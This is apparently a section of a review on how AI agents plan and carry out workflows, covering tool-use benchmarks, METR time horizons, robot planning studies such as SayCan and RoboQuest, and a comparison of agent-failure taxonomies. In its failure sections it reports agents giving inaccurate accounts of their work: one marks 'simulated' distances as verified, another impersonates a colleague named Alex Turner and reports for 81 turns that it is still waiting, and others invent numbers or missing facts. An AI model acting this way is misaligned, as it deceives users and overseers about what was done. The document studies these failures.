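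Self-criticism was less useful in step-by-step planning. Given the list of errors, none of the six models improved its score by criticising itself, and five did worse. Criticism from the critic model, given the same list, raised all six scores, but by less than 10 points. A critic's advice could also do harm, as when one model accepted advice to save time, skipped a necessary tool call and used invented numbers instead.

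### Does a written workflow help the agent that carries it out?

Giving an agent a plan can help it complete more tasks. In 2024, Qiao and colleagues gave generated workflows to GPT-4 to guide it through household tasks in ALFWorld. Its success rate rose from 27.14% to 40.71% in familiar kinds of scene and from 28.36% to 47.01% in unfamiliar ones. If they used the standard set of 134 unfamiliar games, which would fit these percentages, GPT-4 completed 63 games with the workflows and 38 without them.

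That is a large gain from a low starting point, since Yao and colleagues had reached 71% two years earlier with prompts written for each type of task. Some of the gain may have come from information about the tasks rather than planning ahead. For example, o1-preview had misunderstood "a cool potato", and a workflow with a cooling step makes it clear that the agent has to cool the potato.

Sun and colleagues provide a better test, because the agents wrote their own plans. They compared three ways of working on 200 tasks from ToolSandbox, the benchmark with device settings, and 200 from τ²-bench, the customer-service test. In the first, the agent started acting immediately. In the second, it wrote a complete plan and then carried it out. In the third, the agent wrote a plan, Gemini 3 Pro criticised it, and the agent revised it once before starting.

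| Benchmark and model | No plan | Own plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, GPT-4o | 76.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 |
| ToolSandbox, Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.7 | 79.1 | 84.6 |
| ToolSandbox, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| τ²-bench, Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The ToolSandbox scores measure how closely a run resembles the expected one, from 0 to 100, and the τ²-bench scores are average rewards between 0 and 1. Writing a plan raised the score in five of the six comparisons and lowered it slightly in the other, Qwen3-VL on ToolSandbox. Most of the gains were small, but Qwen3-VL improved from 0.47 to 0.58 on τ²-bench.

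Revised plans beat unrevised ones every time. However, the critic apparently had information about the correct solution that the agent lacked. Sun and colleagues instructed it not to reveal any answers, but its criticism could still guide the agent toward them. A company handling a new request would not have such a critic. The experiment shows that better plans lead to better runs, but not how much an ordinary critic would help.

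A workflow can also come from someone who already knows the job. *FlowBench* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gave agents written procedures for 51 kinds of work, such as taking restaurant orders and arranging deliveries. The researchers summarised each procedure as ordinary text from sources such as WikiHow, and human annotators checked it. GPT-4 then converted the text into Python-like code and into a flowchart in Mermaid, a simple language for diagrams. The flowcharts can branch because each arrow has a condition, such as what the user asks for. All the agents worked step by step in a ReAct loop.

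The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the agent achieved all the user's goals, when it knew in advance which procedure applied.

| Model | No procedure | Text | Code | Flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1 | 41.7 | 43.2 | 42.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 31.9 | 41.5 | 37.8 | 40.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 29.8 | 37.0 | 31.3 | 34.9 |

Every format helped every model, but none was always the best. Code helped GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest of the three models, only a little. GPT-4-Turbo did best, at 45.3%, when it received all three formats together. Flowcharts had a clearer advantage in a narrower test, where the agent only had to choose the next call in a prepared conversation. GPT-4o's F1 score in that test was 75.5 with a flowchart, about 69 with text or code, and 66.3 with no procedure. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a flowchart helps the model find its current position in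 the procedure.

These figures are for old models, and GPT-4-Turbo judged the results, but the experiment separates two benefits of a workflow. A procedure written by an expert contains facts the model may not know, such as a company's refund rule, while a plan the model writes for itself can only organise what it already knows. This may be why expert procedures raised GPT-4o's success rate by about 7 points while its own plans made little difference on τ²-bench, though the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

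### Long tasks and explicit plans

The strongest evidence for step-by-step work is the length of the tasks that agents now complete. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this length with time horizons. Its researchers have skilled people do a set of tasks, mainly in software, and record how long they take. They then have each model attempt the same tasks and fit a curve to its results:

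P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b log t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the model's results. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which the model has an even chance of success, so a = b log *t*. It measures how hard the tasks are for people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that on tasks agents can complete, they are usually several times faster than people.

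GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research and that their capabilities in this work were becoming harder to measure.

Exact time horizons are uncertain. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted that the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the rate of growth hardly changed. Fithian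 (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Even so, the lower end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than twice GPT-5's estimated time horizon.

It is much less clear how much these agents plan explicitly. METR chooses a harness for each model, and its examples include ReAct, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A ReAct loop doesn't require a plan before the first action, and in Claude Code the model can write a plan or a script or just start working. METR reports whether the agents succeeded, not whether they wrote a plan or followed it. An agent may also plan in its reasoning without writing anything a user or program could check. The results therefore show that agents can complete long tasks without a harness that requires a full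 workflow in advance, but the agents may still have planned, and a written workflow might have helped them.

The choice of tasks also favours working step by step. METR describes a typical long task as repairing a complex system in which each repair reveals new problems, so nobody could write the full workflow at the start. Software also gives frequent feedback, because an agent can run a test after each change. Models are weaker where success is harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of them useful.

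METR also excludes much of the work for which complete planning is most useful. It counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, because people or agents could work on them in parallel. If booking a trip takes a person an hour, an agent that books trips for a thousand employees does 1,000 hours of human work without needing a long time horizon. The agent would still benefit greatly from a workflow that shows which bookings can run at the same time.

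## Workflows for robots and simulated bodies

In embodied tasks, each step changes where the robot is, what it holds and what it can reach. A software agent can still call all its other tools after booking a flight, but a robot that has just picked up a carton of milk may be unable to open the fridge because its gripper is full. A workflow for a robot therefore has to track preconditions, which must hold before a step can start, and effects, which are the changes the step makes.

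Suppose someone asks a one-armed robot to put the milk away. The robot starts in the kitchen doorway with an empty gripper, the milk is on the counter, and the fridge is closed.

| Step | What it needs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Go to the fridge | clear path | robot at the fridge |
| 2. Open the fridge | robot at the fridge, gripper empty | door open |
| 3. Go to the counter | clear path | robot at the counter |
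| 4. Pick up the milk | robot at the counter, gripper empty | milk in the gripper |
| 5. Return to the fridge | clear path | robot at the fridge |
| 6. Put the milk inside | robot at the fridge, door open, milk in the gripper | milk in the fridge, gripper empty |
| 7. Close the fridge | robot at the fridge, door open, gripper empty | door closed |

These seven steps work in only one order. Most of the dependencies are state dependencies, such as opening the door before putting the milk inside. The robot also has to open the fridge before picking up the milk, but for a different reason. It needs an empty gripper to open the door, and picking up the milk fills the gripper. A robot can sometimes get around such a conflict with extra steps. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes a one-armed robot that took a bag of chips out of a drawer, put it on the counter,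 closed the drawer and picked the bag up again.

The table assumes that every skill works, but the gripper may slip off the door handle. It also assumes that the robot can correct its mistakes, which it can't do if the carton falls and bursts. Finally, it assumes that someone knows where the milk is; otherwise the robot has to search for it first.

### SayCan: choosing a skill that is useful and possible

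The robot with the chips ran SayCan, which combines two estimates to choose its next skill:

chance of making progress ∝ chance that the skill is the right next step × chance that the skill succeeds now

A language model scores a short description of every skill the robot has. A second model, a value function trained by reinforcement learning, estimates from the camera image whether each skill will succeed. The robot multiplies the two estimates for each skill, runs the skill with the highest product, adds its description to the prompt, and repeats until "done" scores highest.

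For example, suppose a user says, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" The language model might score "pick up the sponge" at 0.5 and "find a sponge" at 0.3. If no sponge is in view, these actions might have a 0.1 and 0.9 chance of success. Multiplying each score by the action's chance of success gives 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. These numbers are illustrative, but the robot did respond to this request by finding a sponge and bringing it to the user.

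Ahn, Brohan and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, where it had learned its skills, SayCan chose a correct sequence for 84% of them and carried out 74%. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%, so changing rooms affected execution far more than planning. Without the value function, only 67% of the plans were correct. The difference was largest for instructions that depended on the robot's current situation, such as whether it was already holding the can. SayCan planned 64% of these correctly, compared with 18% without the value function, though there were only 11 of them.

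SayCan adds a skill's description to the prompt whether or not the skill worked, so the language model may continue as if a failed step had succeeded. Its successor, Inner Monologue, addressed this by adding feedback. SayCan also compares only the skills' immediate chances of success. Picking up the milk may look easy while the fridge is still closed, so the robot has to rely on the language model's general knowledge to open the door first.

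### Separating the parts of a plan

A robot's success rate doesn't show whether it failed because it misunderstood the request, ordered its steps badly or was wrong about what an action does. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests four abilities separately. The milk examples below are illustrative.

| Ability | What the model receives | What it writes | Example |
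|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | starting state, request in plain words | formal goal | milk in the fridge, door closed |
| Subgoal decomposition | starting state, formal goal | series of intermediate states | door open, then milk in the gripper, then milk in the fridge |
| Action sequencing | starting state, formal goal, rules for actions | list of actions | the seven steps above |
| Transition modelling | starting state, formal goal, names of actions | preconditions and effects | opening the fridge needs an empty gripper |

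"Embodied Agent Interface" tested 18 models in two household simulators, BEHAVIOR and VirtualHome. Some models confused the goal with the steps toward it. When the task was to drink water, GPT-4o included an open freezer in the final goal. Models also took everyday language too literally. When asked to serve a meal, they all put the chicken on the table instead of on a plate.

In action sequencing, the most common problem was a missing step, such as taking something out of a closed box without opening it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 60% of the BEHAVIOR tasks and left out a necessary step in 25%, while o1-preview completed 81% and left out a necessary step in 6%. In VirtualHome, o1-preview completed 65% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 76%, partly because o1-preview more often wrote answers that the program couldn't read or named things that didn't exist.

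The transition-modelling test shows why it can be misleading to count a plan as a success before running it. A program gave the models' preconditions and effects to a classical planner and checked whether the planner could find a plan. With Gemini 1.5 Pro's rules for VirtualHome, the planner found one in 91.9% of tasks, although those rules matched the experts' rules poorly, with an F1 score of 34.1 out of 100. A missing precondition makes a plan easier to find because the planner has fewer conditions to satisfy. If the rules don't require the gripper to be empty, the planner can have the robot open the fridge while holding the milk.

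### From named skills to movements

These tests used 2024 models and named actions such as "open". *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) included 1,128 tasks in four simulated environments and also tested lower-level control. In two environments, the model chose named skills. In the third, it navigated by small moves and turns, and in the fourth, it set a robot arm's position, angle and grip with seven numbers.

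Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with named skills, completing 64.0% and 68.0% of the tasks in the two household environments. GPT-4o did best with lower-level actions, scoring 57.7% in navigation but only 28.9% with the arm. Removing the camera images cut GPT-4o's navigation score to 17.4% but barely changed its household scores. One likely reason is that the skills handled much of the perception. In one of the household environments, "find an apple" was a single action, so the model didn't have to choose where to look.

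By 2026, general-purpose models could control robot arms directly, and researchers also paired them with learned motor policies. One such policy is π0.5, a network trained on robot demonstrations to turn images and instructions into movements. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) compared both approaches on 15 simulated kitchen tasks, with five attempts per task. In the combined system, π0.5 proposed movements, and GPT-6 Astra accepted them, replaced them or gave the policy a new subgoal.

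| Kitchen tasks | π0.5 alone | GPT-6 Astra alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-skill tasks the policy had trained on | 52% | 28% | 52% |
| Longer tasks the policy had trained on | 12% | 16% | 28% |
| Longer tasks new to the policy | 4% | 56% | 36% |
| All tasks | 22.7% | 33.3% | 38.7% |

Overall, the combined system succeeded only four more times in 75 attempts than GPT-6 Astra alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The results by type of task suggest that the policy helps with familiar tasks and hinders new ones. On ten tasks from RoboDojo, a benchmark for two-armed robots for which π0.5 had specific training, the combined system succeeded in 48% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra alone in 26%.

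Pairing a reasoning model with a robot policy also works much better if the reasoning model checks the movements. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports a RoboDojo test in which GPT-6 Astra named subgoals and the policy π0.5 carried them out without review. This succeeded in 5.8% of attempts, compared with 6.9% for π0.5 alone and 15.6% for GPT-6 Astra alone. When GPT-6 Astra reviewed the proposed movements before they ran, success rose to 23.6%. Reviewing four movements at a time gave 25.8% and used about a third as many tokens. Subgoals evidently helped little when the policy often failed and nothing corrected it.

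Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, had GPT-6 Astra control real robots without a learned policy or demonstrations. It reliably picked up and put down simple objects, but completed only 40% of attempts overall. In the real-robot tests in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, it succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to move rigid objects but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug.

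Extra attempts help more in simulation than on real robots. With ten times the usual number of steps, GPT-6 Astra's success on RoboDojo roughly tripled, but even in simulation it could not recover the liquid from an overturned cup. On real robots, a collision can trigger a protective stop that ends the trial, and motors can overheat.

### RoboQuest: tasks that withhold a necessary fact

*RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can discover what they need to know by acting. The instructions state the goal but leave out a fact the agent needs. The ten tasks take place in simulated kitchens, where the agent controls an arm on a moving base. Three tasks involve searching for objects, three inspecting them, and four testing how something behaves.

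The agent has four tools: move the arm, drive the base, wait, and stop. None of them locates or grasps an object for it. At each decision, the agent receives three camera images and the robot's position. It can make up to 200 decisions and has to press a physical button when it thinks it has finished. The first press ends the episode, which counts as a failure if even one object is misplaced.

Six models each attempted the same 50 versions of every task, for a total of 500 episodes per model. The table lists success rates for the top four.

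| Task | Hidden fact | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked Storage | where the target and the tokens that unlock it are | 28% | 28% | 6% | 12% |
| Search Room | where the targets are | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Blackout Search | where the targets are, in the dark | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Painted Cubes | marks on unseen faces | 36% | 30% | 14% | 18% |
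| Marked Mugs | labels underneath | 34% | 38% | 16% | 6% |
| Unfamiliar Containers | how each box opens, and which boxes hold the items | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Puzzle Box | which bolts block which | 90% | 96% | 68% | 72% |
| Stamp Composition | what each stamp prints | 2% | 14% | 2% | 8% |
| Wobbly Stand | which legs are short | 32% | 10% | 24% | 4% |
| Odd Parcel | which parcels differ in weight | 10% | 10% | 8% | 2% |
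| Average | | 23.8% | 23.2% | 13.8% | 12.2% |

Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 11.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 2.0%. Including Puzzle Box raises the averages considerably. Without it, Gemini 4 Argon averaged 16.4% and GPT-6 Astra 15.1%. The paper's results table appears to swap the labels for the averages with and without Puzzle Box, but the text and the individual scores both support 23.8% and 23.2% as the averages with it.

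The limit of 200 decisions doesn't explain the scores of zero in Blackout Search. In the scripted demonstrations, the robot carries a lantern from place to place. When the researchers converted these demonstrations into the agents' tool calls, 96% stayed within the limit. A version of π0.5 trained on such demonstrations solved one of 500 episodes. It has no memory of earlier steps, so it can't keep track of where it has already looked.

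### Why the agents failed

Liu, Majumder and colleagues tested eight skills separately, supplying any hidden facts, to find out whether the agents simply couldn't control the robot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 80% of these trials, Claude Opus 5.5 in 81% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 72%. All three placed objects on a counter target in at least 90% of trials, but opened a drawer or cabinet in only 30% to 60%.

A program then examined the failed episodes of these three models. For each requirement an agent had not met, the program looked for the first error the agent never repaired. If a robot left two of three objects off a tray because it never found one and dropped the other, the episode counted half as missing evidence and half as an execution failure.

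| First unrepaired error | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence: the agent never uncovered a necessary fact | 39% | 38% | 41% |
| Wrong decision: the fact was visible, but the agent ignored it or acted against it | 25% | 34% | 29% |
| Execution: the agent chose a suitable action, but the movement failed | 23% | 21% | 19% |
| Side effect: the action worked but disturbed something the task needed | 13% | 7% | 12% |

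The agents usually missed evidence because they didn't open a hiding place they had seen, such as a drawer or box. Objects in unopened hiding places account for about a quarter of all failures, and most of these places had appeared in the agent's images at least five times. The harness may have contributed, because it kept the full text of the episode but only the images from the last two observations. An agent that didn't write down that a drawer was still closed could easily lose track of it.

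"Missing evidence" also includes failures where the agent reached the limit on decisions. Missing evidence or wrong decisions in episodes that reached this limit made up 19% of all failures for GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5.5. Some of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures may therefore have happened more because it worked slowly than because it decided to stop searching.

Side effects were often permanent. In Marked Mugs, each mug contains two balls, and the robot has to lift or tilt the mug to read the label underneath. An empty bowl in each scene could hold the balls safely, but the agents used it in only 2 to 8 of their 50 episodes. Across Marked Mugs and Wobbly Stand, only a third of the balls that came out of a mug or rolled off the stand were back in place at the end. A careful workflow would include emptying the mug into the bowl before tilting it.

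Liu, Majumder and colleagues conclude that execution is not the main bottleneck. The failure shares support this for what went wrong first, but they don't show how often the agents would succeed if they explored better. A robot can't drop an object it never finds, so failures from missing evidence hide later execution failures. In two of the search tasks, GPT-6 Astra opened 52 of the 58 target compartments it tried and took out 30 of the 38 targets it tried to grasp. If opening and grasping succeeded independently at these rates, GPT-6 Astra would retrieve about 71% of hidden targets even with perfect search, and all three targets in a three-target task only about 36% of the time. That would still be a large improvement on its score of zero in Search Room, but dropped objects and stuck drawers would then cause many of the failures.

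### Discovering a dependency graph by trial

In Puzzle Box, the agent has to take an object out of a box whose lid is locked by a chain of sliding bolts. Each bolt is a step in the action graph, with an arrow to any bolt it blocks. In some episodes, the agent can see which bolts block which. In others, a cover hides this, and the agent has to find the order by pulling bolts.

The procedure from the first section for finding a valid order also works here: remove a step with no incoming arrows, then repeat. The agent can't see the arrows, but it can test for them, since a bolt that slides has nothing left blocking it:

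```
repeat until the lid is free:
    pull a bolt that has not been tried since the last one moved
    if it slides: mark it as moved and make the blocked bolts available again
    if it does not: mark it as blocked
```

With five bolts in a chain, this takes between 5 and 15 pulls. The real boxes are somewhat harder because they can include decoy bolts, and some wrong moves jam another part until the agent reverses them. The agent mainly needs to remember which bolts it has tried, because otherwise it may keep pulling one that can't move yet.

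The table compares boxes with chains of four or five bolts.

| Model | Success, bolts visible | Success, bolts covered | Average decisions, visible | Average decisions, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.4% | 96.4% | 85 | 120 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72.2% | 60.1% | 106 | 150 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.4% | 36.8% | 94 | 176 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | 34.6% | 107 | 175 |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded about as often with the cover on as with it off, but needed more decisions. Gemini 4 Argon probably did well on the covered boxes too, since it solved 45 of the 50 boxes overall, but the researchers don't report the two conditions separately for it. The two Claude models did very well when they could see the dependencies and much worse when they had to discover them. In 12 of its 26 recorded failures on this task, Claude Opus 5.5 pulled a blocked bolt at least three times without changing its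 plan.

Each success rate was probably measured on fewer than 20 episodes. The drop for GPT-6.1 Sol could therefore be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the larger drops for the Claude models. Both Claude models came close to the limit of 200 decisions, so some of their failed attempts might have succeeded with a higher limit.

Unfamiliar Containers shows a similar pattern. When the instructions explained how a box opened, Claude Opus 5.5 opened it in 90% of trials. In the full task, where it had to work out the mechanism, it opened 45% of the boxes it tried. GPT-6 Astra fell from 100% to 70%, and GPT-6.1 Sol from 95% to 78%.

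### What this implies for ordinary housework

Four of the RoboQuest tasks varied whether objects started in view, out of view or under a cover. The three models succeeded on average 19.7% of the time when every object was in view, and 8 to 10 percentage points less when something was out of view or covered. Missing evidence caused almost all of the additional failures. A robot in a real home will often have to look for things, such as a pan in an unfamiliar kitchen, and would probably have the same difficulty.

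RoboQuest's overall success rates are a poorer guide to housework, partly because people rarely ask a robot to identify a parcel with a balance or reproduce a pattern with unmarked stamps. RoboQuest agents also can't ask questions, and they start each episode with no memory of earlier ones. A household robot could ask where the pan is, and if it remembered the answer, it would need to find the pan only once.

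The failure shares also depend on the benchmark's design. Every RoboQuest task withholds a fact, so missing evidence is bound to cause many failures. If the robot already knew where everything was, a larger share of failures would come from grasping, positioning and forgotten steps, but success rates might still be low. In the Galbot Team's tests, which used the same family of simulated kitchens but were not designed around hidden facts, GPT-6 Astra alone succeeded in 33.3% of attempts, compared with 23.2% in RoboQuest. The tasks and harnesses differ too much to attribute the ten-point gap to hidden information.

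RoboQuest is also easier than a home in one respect, because the simulated world pauses while the model thinks. An average episode for GPT-6 Astra took 54 minutes of real time but only about 10 minutes in the simulation. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes a few trials in a simulated apartment where time kept running. In one, GPT-6 Astra noticed that an egg had set and decided to turn off the burner, but it didn't finish doing so until about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and by then the egg had charred. In another, it failed to turn off a tap, and the sink overflowed.

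In a third trial, the robot opened the fridge to put away milk, started carrying fruit to the table and left the door open for almost eight minutes. A check of the final state would have missed this because the fridge was closed by the end. Even the seven-step workflow for the milk would allow it, because its arrows require the robot to close the door after putting the milk inside but set no time limit. To catch such failures, the paper proposes rules with deadlines, such as closing the fridge within a minute of opening it.

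## Failures that recur across settings

Researchers rarely use the same terms for agent failures. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) lists more than sixty error categories from 27 papers on agents. Many of these overlap, as a comparison of five lists shows. Qiao and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues classify mistakes in planned workflows and actions, while Li, Ko and colleagues classify failed runs in ThinkingBox. *ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) classifies errors in tool calls, using 150 requests.

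| Failure | WorfBench | Chat2Workflow | Agent Planning Benchmark | ToolScan | ThinkingBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread goal | – | Consistency | E1, goal understanding | – | – |
| Missing step | Granularity, in part | Consistency, in part | E2, incomplete plan | Too few calls | No state-changing action |
| Broken order or unmet precondition | Graph | Graph | E4, logic | – | Tool usage, in part |
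| Ignored constraint | – | Semantics, in part | E3, constraint violation | Wrong argument value, in part | Wrong state update, in part |
| Invented tool, argument or fact | – | Graph, in part | E6, hallucination | Wrong function name, wrong argument name | – |
| Misused tool or wrong value | – | Semantics | E5, tool use | Wrong argument value, wrong argument type | Wrong state update |
| Stopping early | – | – | E2, premature conclusion | Too few calls | Incomplete user resolution |
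| Repeating without progress | – | – | – | Repeated calls | – |
| Not recovering from an error | – | – | Separate test | – | Tool usage |
| Not refusing an impossible task | – | – | Separate test | – | – |
| Vague step or wrong step size | Explicitness, granularity | – | – | – | – |
| Unreadable output | Format | Format | – | Invalid format | – |

The format categories match most closely. WorfBench's "graph" and E4 are also largely the same, as are "too few calls" and E2. Other labels sound alike but mean different things. E5, "tool use", means that the model misunderstood what a tool does, whereas "tool usage" in ThinkingBox means that a call went wrong and the agent did not recover. E6 covers invented facts and results, but Kokane and colleagues use "hallucination" for invented names of functions and arguments.

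A single mistake can also get a different label at each stage. If a plan for the Seoul trip leaves out the hotel search, the plan has a missing step. When the agent then tries to book without a hotel ID, ToolScan counts a wrong argument value. If the agent ignores the resulting error message, ThinkingBox would probably record a tool usage failure. Failure rates from different benchmarks therefore can't be added or ranked against each other.

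### Misread goals and missing steps

An agent misreads a goal when it works on a different task from the one the user set. In the kitchen example, o1-preview looked for a potato that was already cool instead of cooling one. In a team of agents, the goal can also be changed as one agent passes it to others. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced each of 95 failed multi-agent runs, mostly on question-answering tasks, to the earliest error that caused it to fail. In ten runs, a managing agent had given its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the team never saw the real question.

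Models rarely misread a goal they receive directly. Sun and colleagues found this error in 0.3% of GPT-5's complete plans and 1.7% of GPT-4o's.

Missing steps are more common. In one task from ToolScan, Kokane and colleagues' function-calling benchmark, the user asks for details of the film *Endgame* and where to stream it in the United States. GPT-4 looked up the film but never called the function that lists streaming platforms. Making too few calls was the most common error in the benchmark. On a scale where 1 means no errors, GPT-4o scored 0.59 for this category and at least 0.88 for each of the other six.

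*ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated survival world, describes a similar problem over longer periods. Agents often overlooked small final steps after a long main routine, even if they had read the instructions earlier. Explicit progress counters seemed to keep them focused on the main routine, but the final steps had no counter.

### Broken order and ignored constraints

A plan's steps are in the wrong order if one comes before something it needs. An agent may try to book a flight before searching for one, or a robot may try to open a fridge before emptying its gripper. In Chat2Workflow, some models wrote nodes that used the output of a later node. Sun and colleagues count all such mistakes, along with circular reasoning, as logic errors, but don't penalise an unusual order that works.

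An agent can also run every step correctly and still ignore a constraint that the user or operator set. Kokane and colleagues found that models calling functions tended to ignore optional settings, such as sorting and limits, and use the defaults instead. Constraints are harder to satisfy together than one at a time. Albayaydh and colleagues cite TravelPlanner, a 2024 test of multi-day itineraries, in which GPT-4 met all the conditions in only 0.6% of cases, although it met individual conditions far more often. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and the best system with outside verifiers reached about 65%.

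The table shows how often Sun and colleagues found each error, as a percentage of cases. One case can contain several errors.

| Model | Constraint violated, complete plan | Constraint violated, step by step | Logic error, complete plan | Logic error, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.4 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.7 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.4 | 3.9 | 11.4 | 16.2 |
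| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.0 | 9.0 | 17.5 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4o | 43.7 | 7.4 | 36.4 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 50.0 | 9.9 | 38.1 | 38.4 |

The stronger models make far fewer logic errors in complete plans, but constraint violations remain a problem. GPT-5 got 25.5% of its complete plans wrong, so constraint violations could account for up to two-thirds of its failures.

In step-by-step planning, the pattern reverses, and logic errors outnumber constraint violations for every model in the table. This is probably because one to three actions give a model few chances to break a limit on the whole task, such as a total budget, but those actions have to fit a run already in progress, which leaves less room for a different but valid approach.

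### Invented and wrong values

Models sometimes call functions or use arguments that do not exist. Asked for horror films released between 1970 and 2020, a Llama model in ToolScan wrote "releaseend" for an argument called "endyear". A strict schema prevents these errors, but a model can still invent a plausible value. In a study cited by Albayaydh and colleagues, models tended to make up missing information instead of asking the user for it.

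In problem solving, agents also invent results. When one team in Wang and colleagues' sample had to find gyms near a location, a verifying agent noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Other agents passed a placeholder to a tool, such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" in place of a real key. Such inventions were the original error in 26% of the failed runs.

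An agent can also choose a value that is valid but wrong for the task. In one ToolScan task, the user wants jokes about food, and GPT-3.5 requests jokes about the workplace. The function accepts both categories, so it returns no error. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes a similar problem in data analysis, where a missing filter or a wrong ID can produce a faulty result that later steps reuse as if it were correct. The final answer may then be wrong even though it agrees with all the intermediate results.

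### Stopping early and repeating without progress

Kokane and colleagues found that GPT models sometimes answered the first question in a request and then stopped. In an average of 2.9% of ThinkingBox failures, the agent looked up what it needed but never made the required change. In another 7.0%, the agent attempted a change but left the conversation unresolved, for example by not asking for a necessary confirmation.

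Sometimes the harness, rather than the agent, ends the run. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system, and found that 26 had stopped when a model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. None of the five lists has a category for this.

An agent can also fail by not stopping. Armin Catovic's *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (2026) describes a data agent at the software company Funnel. In one run, the model GLM-5.2 executed the same database query 254 times, and in another it repeated a query 113 times. In one of these runs, the model was trying to get more data from a tool that showed only a 20-row preview. Every call succeeded, so no error message prompted the agent to try something else.

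These runs came from a randomised comparison with Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 took 7.8 seconds per model call and Opus took 18.1, but GLM averaged 19 tool calls per task compared with 11 for Opus, so it took 14% longer overall. Catovic attributes much of the failure to the harness, which had unclear tool descriptions, no protection against repeated calls, and saved instructions that mentioned nonexistent tables and fields. Opus worked around most of these faults, so the failure depended on both the model and the harness. A limit on identical calls would have stopped it in either case.

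An agent can also repeat itself by waiting. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Similarly, the embodied agent in RoboQuest kept pulling a blocked bolt.

Detecting a loop doesn't always end it. In several of Wang and colleagues' runs, a coordinating agent detected the loop and wrote a new plan. The new plan changed the next action but relied on the same mistaken belief, so the loop returned in a different form.

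### When a tool fails

Sun and colleagues' broken-tool setting replaced the result of an important tool call with an error and added a substitute tool to the list. The table shows what the models did next.

| Model | Switched to the substitute | Used another tool for a different action | Retried the broken tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.0% | 18.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.7% | 16.7% | 4.3% |
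| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.7% | 14.7% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5 | 76.3% | 17.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3% | 28.3% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 46.3% | 6.3% |

Sun and colleagues treat switching as the best response. That is reasonable when a substitute is available, but a single retry may be the right response to a timeout. The test also ends after one action, so it doesn't show whether the agent would have completed the task.

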